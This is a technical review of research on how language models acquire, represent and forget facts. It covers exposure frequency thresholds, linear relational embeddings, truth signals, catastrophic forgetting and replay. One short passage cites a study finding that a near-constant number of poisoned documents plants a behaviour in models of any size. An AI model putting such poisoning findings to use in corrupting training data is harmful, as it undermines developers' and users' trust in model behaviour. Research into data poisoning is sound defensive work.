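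### Making facts more frequent

A developer could cross the threshold by adding more curated text, but more may not be available, or increasing its share of the training data may harm the model's other abilities. Gu and colleagues tested two methods that raise the frequency of individual facts without changing the mixing ratio, and both improved recall.

The first is to discard some of the facts at random. At a ratio of 0.2, training on only 160,000 of the 320,000 people doubles how often each remaining person appears, which has the same effect on their frequency as raising the ratio to 0.4 and keeping everyone. If this lifts the remaining people above the critical frequency, the model can learn more people in total despite training on fewer. The best population is the largest one whose members all stay above that frequency. For example, if the critical ratio for 320,000 people were 0.3,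 a developer limited to 0.2 would do best to keep roughly 200,000 of them.

The second remedy is to add a compact version of each biography, such as a bare list of the name and attributes. If the original takes 100 tokens and the compact version takes 25, and each gets half of the biography tokens, every person appears 2.5 times as often as before. Nobody has to be left out, and the model still trains on full sentences.

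Both remedies also increase the total number of exposures in a run of fixed length, so their success alone doesn't show that frequency, rather than the total, is what matters. The stronger evidence for a critical frequency is that 3,000 exposures were not enough to learn the facts at a ratio of 0.2.

### Capacity or forgetting

Chang and colleagues' learnability threshold is the longest gap between exposures at which gains can still add up. It also implies that training longer won't help with sufficiently rare facts. Both explanations also predict that larger models will do better, since Chang and colleagues found that gains generally faded sooner in the smaller of their two models. A 2026 review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, lists limited capacity separately from another possible cause, that rare facts produce sparse and erratic gradients.

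Complete fading between exposures probably did not stop the 70-million-weight model from learning the facts. At 60 to 100 tokens per biography, each person appeared about once every 100 to 160 million tokens. Chang and colleagues estimated that complete fading took billions of tokens at the earliest for duplicates in their small-batch runs. But their model was 100 times larger, and a much smaller one may forget far sooner.

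Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, connect the two explanations. They start from the usual scaling law

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants fitted separately from those above. With unlimited data, the last term disappears, but A/N^α remains. A small model must therefore fail to learn something that a larger one can learn, however long it trains.

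To find out what that is, they trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some common and some rare. Each task consists of several features, and all the tasks share an encoder with room for a limited number of them. The team proved that the best encoder keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task

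This is the knapsack rule again, for items that all take up the same space.

They also worked out what happens to a feature below the cut-off. When an example of a rare task arrives, the network learns a little about it. Training on common tasks then overwrites the rare feature unless it has higher utility than the least useful common feature the network could keep in its place. A larger network already has the features required for the common tasks, so their gradients are weak and leave the rare feature mostly intact.

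On this account, the capacity theory predicts which facts a model will eventually keep, and forgetting is how the model loses the others during training.

Huang and colleagues then varied the gap between exposures while holding frequency fixed. They withheld a rare task for a number of steps, up to 1,280 in one example, and then trained on all the missed examples in one enlarged batch. Longer gaps worsened learning in networks of every size, but much more in small ones. Small networks briefly learned the task after each batch and forgot it before the next, while large ones retained enough to build on.

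They found the same effect of spacing in language models. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with small invented tasks inserted. In one task, the model had to learn a hidden ordering of 100 arbitrary tokens from comparisons between pairs. The examples were inserted one in every batch, 10 every 10 batches, or in larger groups at longer gaps, up to 100 every 100 batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones left the model with a higher loss on the task.

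Cosine similarity measures how closely the gradient from ordinary text lines up with the direction that would improve this task. At 0, the two are at right angles and do not interfere. In the neurons most involved in the task, the similarity averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-weight model, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-weight model. Ordinary text was therefore moving the small model back and forth along the direction it needed for the task.

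These results are evidence against a pure capacity explanation, in which spacing should make no difference if frequency stays the same, but they are not conclusive for facts. The tasks have a structure that a model can generalise from, whereas a person's birthplace has to be stored separately. Adam also limits how far one step can move the weights, so 100 examples in one batch may teach less than 100 spread over many batches, even if the model forgets nothing.

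A cleaner experiment would train models above and below the critical size on invented facts, varying the spacing between exposures while keeping their frequency and number fixed. If a large model with plenty of spare capacity still failed to learn widely spaced facts, forgetting would be a separate limit. If a small model failed at every spacing when tested well after the last exposure, capacity would be the more likely cause.

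Another test would be to take a model that already knows the biographies and continue training it on a mixture below the critical ratio. The capacity theory predicts that the model will eventually forget them, because the best solution has no room for them. If the model kept them, the original failure to learn them would have come from slow optimization, such as a very long loss plateau.

### Exposure count or exposure frequency

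Two experiments with the same exposure frequency but very different exposure counts help to compare the effects of the two. In Lu and Zhang's web-text runs, a person with ten exposures took up about 0.00006 percent of the training text, as did each person in the biographies at a ratio of 0.2. Lu and Zhang's 40-million-weight model recalled about 20 percent of facts after those ten exposures, while the 70-million-weight model trained on the biographies recalled almost nothing after 3,000. Having 300 times as many exposures brought no advantage, although the runs also differed in length, learning-rate schedule and test, which limits what can be concluded from the comparison.

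Count still matters before capacity becomes the limit, because a model cannot learn a fact it has never seen. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) derives a threshold of this kind for mixtures of real and synthetic data. A model begins to learn rare knowledge, beyond rank k in order of frequency, once the training set reaches a size of about

k^β / π

where π is the share of real data and β describes how quickly frequency falls with rank. If frequency is proportional to k^(−β), this is roughly the point at which the item of rank k has appeared a fixed number of times in the real data. Model size doesn't enter the formula, so enough additional data always gets a fact past the threshold. That may be a good description of a model with capacity to spare, but it cannot describe the 70-million-weight model.

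*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a near-constant number of documents was enough to plant a behaviour in models of different sizes. This could be evidence that exposure count matters rather than frequency, but for facts, the capacity theory can also produce a nearly constant count, because developers usually train larger models on more text. If a model is ten times larger and trains on ten times as much text, a fact with the same exposure count is ten times rarer, but the critical frequency falls by a factor of 14 to 19. The number of exposures at the threshold therefore falls by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.9.

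Dilution should reduce recall when the amount of text grows but the model stays the same size, and Wei and colleagues found that recall did fall in the Hubble experiments. Forgetting could also explain that result, because copies of the same text were farther apart in the larger corpus.

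## From a stored fact to one the model can use

A model can store a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this with the simplest version of their biographies, in which each of 100,000 people has a single biography and the sentences always come in the same order. After training on these, the model correctly predicted the first token of more than 99 percent of the values. The team then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it how the questions work, and tested it on the other half, where it answered 9.7 percent of the questions correctly.

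A model with 682 million weights also failed after 1,350 exposures to each person, under every fine-tuning setting the team tried, so neither model size nor exposure count explains the failure. Birth dates were a partial exception, at 33 percent accuracy, probably because they always came right after the name.

Varying the text made a large difference, even though the team kept the model and the training settings the same:

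| Training text for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, standard order | 9.7% |
| One biography, one random order | 4.4% |
| One biography, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

### Where the model encodes the fact

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to the trained models and stopped at six positions, one just before each value. At each position, they trained a classifier to predict all six attributes from the vector in the last layer. (The classifier was linear apart from a small adjustment to the embedding layer.)

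In the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified a person's employer about 2 percent of the time until the position just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to almost 100 percent. The model had evidently tied the employer to all the preceding text rather than to the person. It could complete the biography using a rule such as "born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta", but a question contains only the name. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier identified all six attributes with almost perfect accuracy before the text stated any of them.

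When a biography's sentences always come in the same order, the model can predict the employer just as well from the earlier attributes as from the name, and either route lowers the loss equally. Shuffling the sentences leaves the name as the only clue that is always available. A loss near zero on the value tokens therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can recall the fact from the name, unless the text forces it to rely on the name, as the biographies used by Zucchet and colleagues do.

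Varied wording is not enough if two attributes always appear in the same order. In one version of the data, the wording and the order of three pairs of attributes varied, but the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the city of work. The classifier predicted the second attribute of each pair much better once the text had stated the first.

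Adding questions to the original training also helps. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies of everyone with questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. But four fifths of the training entries were questions, far more than in ordinary pretraining.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-3B, which had already been trained on ordinary text. They trained it on one biography for each of 10,000 invented people. It answered 35.9 percent of the test questions correctly when the practice questions came after the biographies, and 74.7 percent when the two were mixed. Both versions could complete at least 97 percent of the biographical statements. When the practice questions came last, accuracy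 fell from 79 percent for birth dates, at the start of each biography, to 16 percent for employers, near the end.

The probes suggest that the question format was not the main problem. The model's internal vectors for a question differed considerably from its vectors at the same attribute in a full biography, but much less from its vectors for a single biographical sentence. Most of the difference came from the long text before the value, as one would expect if the model had tied the value to that text.

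### Co-occurrence as a substitute for the relation

A model may answer simple questions about a fact correctly without having fully learned the fact. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argue that models often learn only which words appear together. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on invented facts, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lions.

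One training set stated each fact directly, in ten wordings, and the other only implied it. For example, a passage would assign colours to several cities, including green to Copperton, and then state that the capital of Andoria is green. As a result, the correct city appeared alongside the country no more often than the wrong ones did.

The test uses two ratios of probabilities:

comparison ratio = p(Copperton after "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(another city after the same words)

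negation ratio = p(Copperton after "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(Copperton after "The capital city of Andoria is not")

If the model has learned the relation, the logarithms of both ratios should be well above 0. After direct statements, the logarithms for the 8-billion-weight Llama were 13.6 and 0.003. The model strongly preferred Copperton to other cities, but adding "not" made practically no difference. After the indirect passages, the logarithms were 2.1 and 3.4.

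The two versions of this model also differed in how well they could use the facts:

| Test | Direct statements | Indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question (which city is famous for lions?) | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Common-sense comparison (which city's animal is faster?) | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two facts combined | 38.8% | 92.5% |

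Some of this advantage may come from practice, because the indirect passages require the model to pick one of several candidates, as in a multiple-choice question. Practice is a less convincing explanation for the results on questions that combine facts. When these questions covered real facts recently added to Wikipedia, indirect passages raised accuracy from 61.3 to 74.6 percent, a smaller but still substantial gain.

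These results are compatible with those of Allen-Zhu and Li, whose model answered simple questions well once its training text varied in both wording and sentence order. That variation was not enough for the harder tests.

Zhang, Li and Wu also undid the changes from fine-tuning layer by layer. After fine-tuning on direct statements, accuracy on simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on changes in the lowest third of layers. After fine-tuning on indirect passages, both depended on changes in the lowest third.

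They suggest that co-occurrence is easier to learn than the relation and brings the training loss down to its minimum, which leaves almost no gradient for learning the relation. To test this, they reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their values before fine-tuning and trained the model on the same direct statements again. The loss jumped and fell a second time, and accuracy rose from 58.2 to 71.3 percent on multiple choice and from 38.8 to 51.2 percent on combined facts. Training to minimize the loss thus helps explain why learning stopped early, and the loss was also a misleading measure of what the model had learned, because a loss at its minimum looks like complete success.

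### A linear map from subject to object

Another way to study how a model represents facts is to test whether one simple rule maps the subjects of a relation to their objects. For example, a model completes the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Here s is the vector at the end of the name in a middle layer, and o is the vector at the last position in the last layer, from which the model produces its answer. F stands for all the nonlinear steps between s and o.

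Close to a particular subject s₁, one can approximate F by a straight-line rule:

F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁)

The matrix J₁, called the Jacobian, records how fast each number in the output changes as each number in s changes. Averaging over several subjects of the same relation, usually eight, gives a single rule for all of them:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here W is the average of the Jacobians, and b is the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ over the eight subjects. The averaged slope is usually too shallow, so the constant β scales it up. This rule is called the linear relational embedding, or LRE.

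Two scores measure the quality of an LRE. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the LRE gives the same first token as the model. Causality tests the LRE in reverse. Researchers use it to calculate a change to the vector for Miles Davis that should make the model answer "guitar", then apply the change and check whether the model gives that answer.

Linear approximations fit some relations far better than others. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which introduced the method for transformers, reports that no linear approximation exceeded 6 percent faithfulness for the chief executives of companies, even though GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies.

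### Linear structure and co-occurrence

Merullo and colleagues asked whether training data explains these differences. They took 25 factual relations and excluded one in which 74 percent of the answers were "Antarctica". They fitted LREs at eight checkpoints of OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, from 41 billion to two trillion tokens, and in the finished GPT-J. For each relation, they counted how often its subjects and objects had appeared together in the training data by each of these points. They relied mainly on causality, because an early checkpoint can score high on faithfulness simply by giving the same answer to everything.

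Causality averaged above 0.9 once the subject-object pairs in a relation had co-occurred in the training data an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Causality correlated more strongly with co-occurrence (0.82) than with mentions of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). Larger models may need fewer exposures, but three models are too few to tell.

The same threshold applied at every stage of training. Relations with enough co-occurrences already had good LREs at the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens. This suggests that the number of exposures matters more here than their frequency, since 1,000 co-occurrences in 41 billion tokens is about 50 times as frequent as 1,000 in two trillion.

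These thresholds apply to averages over whole relations, not to single facts. If nine pairs in a relation co-occur ten times each and a tenth co-occurs 10,000 times, the average is 1,009, although nine of the ten facts are rare. The results are also only correlational. Relations with frequent pairs differ from the rest in other ways, such as being about countries rather than stars, and Merullo and colleagues point out that a causal claim would require retraining models on altered data.

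A model can also recall facts without a good LRE. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, but causality was only 44 percent. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average in the full training data. Products and the companies that make them showed a similar mismatch. For foods and their countries of origin, causality was higher than accuracy at one point in training, at 65 percent when accuracy was still 42 percent. These gaps narrowed during training, to an average of 11 percentage points in the final model.

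### Estimating training frequency from representations

If frequent terms have better linear representations, it may be possible to use those representations to estimate how often a term appeared in a model's undisclosed training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, on OLMo's LRE scores and the known counts. They then applied it to GPT-J, on relations left out of its training, after adjusting for the two models' different amounts of training text. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true number.

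| Information used | Object mentions, GPT-J | Object mentions, OLMo | Subject–object pairs, GPT-J | Subject–object pairs, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRE scores | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Output probabilities and accuracy | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Always guessing the average | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

(For the OLMo columns, the team trained the predictor on GPT-J.)

For object mentions in GPT-J, the LRE scores clearly contain information that the output probabilities lack. The higher percentages for subject–object pairs are misleading because most pair counts lie close to the average. Guessing the average already does well, and in OLMo the LRE scores barely improve on it. The method therefore works best for object mentions, even though pair counts are a closer proxy for exposure to a fact.

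The predictor's individual estimates can be far off. It estimated that the constellation Boötes appears 974,550 times in GPT-J's training data when the subject was the star Arcturus, but the true count was 2,817. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times, but the predictor estimated 5,826 mentions when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

### What a subject brings to mind

LREs may reflect subjects more than relations. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, studied 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, where faithfulness ranged from 7.5 percent for people's fathers to 87.5 percent for capital cities. They built a similar linear map from a neutral prompt, a name followed by "is known for", and used it to rank the tokens that a subject's vector makes likely. Although the map used no information about any of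 the 28 relations, LREs tended to be more faithful for relations where it ranked the model's answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

This suggests that an LRE works well when the object is already prominent in the model's representation of the subject. It could also explain the link with co-occurrence, if frequent pairings lead the feed-forward layers to add the object whenever the subject's name appears. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar in their classifier's best case, where the vector at a person's name already contained all six attributes.

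The number of possible answers also affects how faithful an LRE is. LREs for parents were less faithful than the neutral map predicted, while those for universities were more faithful. The score for universities is partly an artefact of checking only the first token, which was "University" for 54 of the 91 people. Rohweder and colleagues therefore call for better datasets, and the problem may also affect earlier LRE results.

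### Recognition before recall

A model may recognize a fact before it can recall it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 150 invented facts, each worded ten ways. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. After every pass through the data, they asked each model to supply the answers and, separately, to judge whether proposed answers were correct.

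For part of training, all eight models judged answers well above chance but still produced almost no correct answers themselves. This gap usually closed with more exposures, and sooner in larger models, but Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end of training. The training loss fell steadily while the gap opened and closed, so it did not show when a model became able to judge answers or to produce them.

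Davidson and colleagues point out that a model judging an answer chooses between two options, while a model generating one must choose each token from its whole vocabulary. Even a small rise in the probability of the right answer could change a judgement, but the model cannot generate that answer until it is more probable than every alternative. A single gradual improvement could therefore enable first recognition and then recall, without a separate mechanism for each.

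The recognition test was also fairly easy. For the wrong answers, the team paired an invented name with a real one, for example by asking whether an invented drug cures malaria. A model could reject these just by detecting that the two names had not appeared together. Zhang, Li and Wu distinguish this kind of co-occurrence knowledge from knowledge of the fact itself.

The team found a similar pattern in commercial models. When asked about basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50 percent of the time, accepted correct scores 80 percent of the time and rejected wrong ones 88 percent of the time. These figures overstate the gap between recalling and judging scores, because guessing would get 50 percent of judgements right but almost no exact scores. If the model knew half of the scores and guessed on the rest, it would judge 75 percent correctly. It averaged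 84 percent, so it probably recognized some scores that it could not recall, though the recall, acceptance and rejection rates each have a margin of error of 5 to 7 points.

Performance also varied with how much has been written about an event. The models did well on recent share prices, which are widely reported, and worse on older events. On winning lottery numbers, which get little lasting coverage, recall stayed below recognition for every year from 2002 to 2024. Coverage is only a rough proxy for exposure, and the controlled experiments used fine-tuning, so nobody has directly tested the order of the two thresholds in pretraining.

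### Separating true from false

Large language models also develop a more general signal that distinguishes true statements from false ones. A linear classifier can often detect this signal in a model's internal vectors, even on topics the classifier was not trained on. "True" here means consistent with the usual claims in the language model's training data.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues studied how such a signal could arise. They began by observing that false statements tend to cluster. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict what follows.

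Their toy model, a single attention layer without feed-forward layers, was trained on sequences of two subject–attribute pairs. Both attributes were correct in 99 percent of sequences and random in the rest. The model memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. A linear signal for truth appeared only after about 7,500 batches, and quite abruptly. At about the same time, the model became less confident in its memorized answers after a false pair.

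A simplified version of the model shows how this can work. The attention layer combines the attribute the model predicts from the first subject with the attribute given in the text. If they match, parts of the two vectors cancel, leaving a shorter vector. Layer normalization, which rescales vectors to a standard length, turns this difference in length into one that a linear classifier can detect. It also sharpens the next prediction after a true pair. The model must memorize the subject's attribute before it can make this comparison.

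The benefit to the loss is tiny. If there are many possible attributes and a share ρ of sequences is true, knowing whether a sequence is true lowers the loss on the second attribute by

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.99, learning the signal lowers the loss by 0.056 nats. The model can still learn the signal from this objective, even though the change would be hard to see on an average loss curve. When every sequence was true, learning the signal could not lower the loss, and the fully trainable models did not develop it.

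The two stages are less distinct in a real model. Ravfogel and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on statements that followed either true or false statements. The classifier score in the table is the chance that a linear classifier ranks a random true context above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training step | Facts recalled | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|
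| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Recall and the truth signal rose together for most of training, perhaps because a real model is trained on new facts throughout. The team also found no evidence that layer normalization produces the signal in Pythia, so the toy model shows one way the signal could arise rather than how it does in practice.

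Davidson and colleagues found the reverse order, with models able to judge facts before they could recall them. But those models had already learned to tell true statements from false ones in general, and only the facts were new. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model had to learn this from scratch, and could compare statements only with the facts it had memorized.

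## How later training overwrites or hides facts

Developers rarely stop training a model after pretraining. They fine-tune it on new text, instructions or questions and answers, and afterwards it often fails to recall facts it knew before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, but at least three different changes can produce it:

- The stored association is damaged, so the name "Dante" no longer leads to Florence anywhere in the network.
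- The association is intact but the route to it is damaged, for example because attention no longer carries information from the name to the last position.
- Both are intact, but a newer answer now has a higher probability.

A wrong answer looks the same in all three cases. The value-token loss doesn't distinguish between them either, because it rises whenever the correct object becomes less probable.

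### Confident answers about strangers

Throughout pretraining, Zucchet and colleagues tested their network on 16,000 invented people who were not in the training data. The best possible loss on these people is the no-knowledge baseline. Shortly after the loss plateau ended, the loss on them rose above this baseline because the network had begun to assign high probability to wrong values. These confident wrong answers, often called hallucinations, appeared together with knowledge of the people in the training data.

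The network may give wrong answers about unfamiliar people because it works like an associative memory. An unfamiliar name overlaps with stored keys, so the memory returns a mixture of other people's values rather than nothing. The network was less confident about people it had not seen than about people it had, so its confidence could be used to detect some of these errors.

### New people and old facts

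The team then fine-tuned the standard network, which had learned facts about 64,000 people, on new people only. Its recall of the original facts dropped within about a hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. The drop was larger when there were more new people.

In some runs, the loss on the old facts rose close to the no-knowledge baseline, yet the network still got some of them right. Even the value-token loss can hide surviving knowledge, because confident errors raise the average. For example, if a network gives the correct major a probability of 0.9 for 40 percent of people and 0.0005 for the rest, its average loss is 4.6 nats, the same as the no-knowledge baseline for majors.

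Mixing old biographies into the new data, known as replay, reduced the final damage but did not prevent the early drop. Further training on people from the original data caused no such drop. In one test, a network recalled about half the attributes of 120,000 people who appeared rarely in the original data. Further training on only those people raised its accuracy on them to nearly 70 percent.

Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning on facts about 4,000 new people, which counted against their first suspicion that changes in attention caused the forgetting. They then trained a network with no attention, only one feed-forward layer of 256 neurons, on 8,192 random key-value pairs. Training it on new pairs reproduced both the sudden loss of old pairs and the partial benefit of replay. They concluded that new facts corrupt the associations in the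 feed-forward layers.

This is good evidence that the collapse doesn't require changes in attention. It is weaker evidence of erasure, since a feed-forward network can also hide a fact it still stores. The team saw a hint of this in some runs, where recall of people learned earlier improved again after the initial drop, although nothing about them had reappeared in training.

### Facts that come back

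Palit, Draye and colleagues, including Zucchet, followed up this observation in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026). They trained a transformer on text about two groups of people, A and B, and then only on text about new people. When the new people's answers overlapped with those of both groups, recall of both declined slowly. When the answers overlapped only with B's, recall of A collapsed, partly recovered and later declined slowly. The recovered facts must have survived in the weights, because the later text never mentioned anyone in A.

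A small associative memory reproduced all three stages. Each subject has the key

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is a vector that all subjects share, e is specific to the subject, and α sets how much the keys have in common. One matrix turns the key into a hidden vector, a normalization step rescales that vector to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns it into probabilities for the answers.

The specific parts of two keys are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of the keys is about α. When training on a new fact moves that fact's hidden vector, it moves every old vector about α times as far in the same direction. If all the new answers come from B's half of the vocabulary, these movements add up, and every vector shifts towards that half. The correct answers for facts about A then rank below other answers, but the answers in A's half keep their order relative to each other. Even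 at the lowest point, most facts about A still had the correct answer ranked first within that half.

Normalization explains the recovery, which never happened without it. If the specific part of a hidden vector has length 1 and a shared part at right angles to it grows from 0 to 3, rescaling shrinks the specific part to about 0.32 of the total length. At first this lowers the loss on the new facts, because their specific parts give high probability to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new subjects, the shared part weakens correct predictions, so training shrinks it and the network recalls the old facts again.

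The slow decline instead happens because the specific parts of the keys overlap slightly, so each new fact also moves each old vector a little in its own direction. These small changes accumulate, and training on the new facts doesn't reverse them.

The team supported this account with interventions. Subtracting the shared shift from the transformer's internal vectors eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. In the small memory, removing the shift barely helped B, whose answers the new facts had reused, because the damage there was mostly to the associations themselves.

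Some of the knowledge that seemed lost early in the original experiments may therefore have been only hidden. It is unclear how much, because attributes for the new and old people apparently came from the same pools. Palit and colleagues saw only a slow decline in a similar case, so a shared shift may not fully explain a collapse within a hundred steps.

### Writing facts one after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one at a time, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, the model trained either on the same statement in two formats or on 24 varied examples, which included rewordings, questions and consequences. After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first 19 if it had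 trained on repeated statements, and 46 percent if it had trained on varied examples.

To find out whether the old or the new training mattered, the team wrote one fact into the model and then ten others, varying the two stages separately. The table shows how many questions about the first fact the model answered correctly at the end.

| Training on the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
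|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model retained earlier facts depended almost entirely on how it learned the later ones. One possible reason is that repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. Direct overlap between successive updates seems to matter less. A penalty that cut this overlap by more than half left accuracy about the same, at 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without it.

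The team also tracked the log probability of one standard statement of each fact. Across the three repeated-statement runs, counting each fact separately in each run, the model answered every question about a fact wrongly in 54 cases. In these cases, the statement still kept a median of 69 percent of the log probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 contained material from a fact written later. The paper's main text attributes these answers to the newest fact, but the count in its appendix includes material from any later fact.

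These results suggest that the model still stored the older facts but gave newer answers instead. The evidence is indirect, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the forgotten facts could be recovered. The model may have remembered the familiar wording of the statement without keeping the fact in a usable form. General damage to the model may also have contributed. Even after training on 20 facts with varied examples, its score on a small set of general tasks had fallen from 81.0 to 62.3 percent.

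O'Neill and colleagues' findings don't contradict those of Zucchet and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Zucchet and colleagues measured how well a network predicted people's attributes in wordings it had never seen for those people, after it was trained on up to thousands of new people. O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability of one standard sentence after training on at most 19 further facts. A model can still give a sentence a high probability when it fails questions about it, and its loss on attributes can be high even if the associations are partly intact. The findings would conflict only if Zucchet and colleagues had shown that the facts were gone and O'Neill and colleagues had shown that they were fully intact, and neither team did. A more direct test would be to remove the shared direction from O'Neill and colleagues' weight updates and check whether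 the old answers return.

### A theory of replay and regularization

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, analysed what happens to old facts if training on new ones continues. Their model is a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, trained by plain gradient descent on facts whose objects are one token long. The score of an object o is a weighted vote by the tokens in the prompt:

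score(o) = Σ a(s) y(o, s)

Here a(s) is the attention to token s, and y(o, s) is how strongly that token supports the object o. The theory assumes that y changes much faster than a, so attention is practically fixed while the associations form.

Under these assumptions, the first theorem shows that the associations approximately converge to values set by how often tokens and objects occur together in the training text, then fluctuate around them. The starting weights don't affect these values, so if the later text contains only new facts, the old ones should eventually disappear. In this model an association changes only when its token appears in training, so forgetting must happen through tokens that the old and new text share, such as template words and common first names.

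Replay changes where training ends up. If a share α of the text is new, the distribution of objects that each token should predict becomes

p = (1 − α) p_old + α p_new

so some support for the old facts remains however long training continues.

Regularization adds a penalty for moving away from the old weights:

penalty = (k/2) Σ ω (θ − θ_old)²

where θ is a weight, ω is its estimated importance for old knowledge, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues conclude that this slows forgetting without changing the end point. That conclusion is weaker than the theorem, because a penalty of this kind normally does move the minimum of the loss. It depends on their further argument that, for facts, some importance weights will always be too small to hold the old associations in place.

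They tested the predictions by training Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B on biographies of 100,000 people and then on biographies of 20,000 new people. Training stopped once accuracy on the new people was high enough. The table gives Qwen's accuracy on the first token of each attribute.

| Later training | Old people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| New biographies only | 25.2% | 95.4% |
| With a penalty, at three strengths | 12.6–23.2% | 93.4–95.2% |
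| With 10% replay, one biography of every old person | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| With 10% replay, two biographies of half the old people | 82.8% | 95.6% |

Replay apparently protects even facts it doesn't contain. In the last row, if the replayed half did as well as the people in the row above, the other half still reached about 71 percent, although none of their biographies reappeared. This makes sense if much of the damage is a change that affects all the old facts at once, but would be hard to explain if each new fact overwrote particular old ones.

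Replay looks more effective here than in the work of Zucchet and colleagues, who found only a partial benefit. Part of the difference is that they also recorded the first steps, where replay failed to prevent the drop, while the table shows only the final models. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, both in base models and in models trained to follow instructions.

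Developers often lack the original training data, but the model can generate a substitute before the new training begins. Wang and colleagues prompt the model with the snippets of new text that receive the most attention. When the generated text made up half the training mix, Pythia got 55.9 percent of first tokens right for people it had learned about before the new training, compared with 21.0 percent for an earlier method of generating replay text. In Qwen, with generated text as a third of the mix, the two methods were almost equal at 68.5 and 67.2 percent, so the advantage may depend on the model.

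The experiments support the theory's predictions about replay better than its prediction of complete forgetting. Training stopped early, when Qwen still correctly predicted a quarter of the old first tokens.

### New facts in unrelated answers

A newly learned fact can also affect answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 1,320 short texts, each built around one of twelve keywords. One text, a fanciful passage about hurricanes, says that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. The team put a single text into 20 to 40 consecutive small training batches and then tested the model on other prompts. After learning the hurricane passage, a model described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

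They call this priming and measure it as a ratio of probabilities, averaged over test prompts:

priming = average of [p(keyword) after training / p(keyword) before training]

Priming was strongest for prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colour, and much weaker elsewhere.

The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword in the new text before training on it. When that probability was below about 0.001, the text usually caused priming, and when it was higher, the text caused very little. The same relation appeared in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. The loss on the keyword therefore predicted priming better than the average loss over the whole text.

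Each keyword appeared in 110 different texts, which the team tested with prompts on the same theme. The relation also held among texts with the same keyword, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because a ratio exaggerates changes in words that were improbable to begin with.

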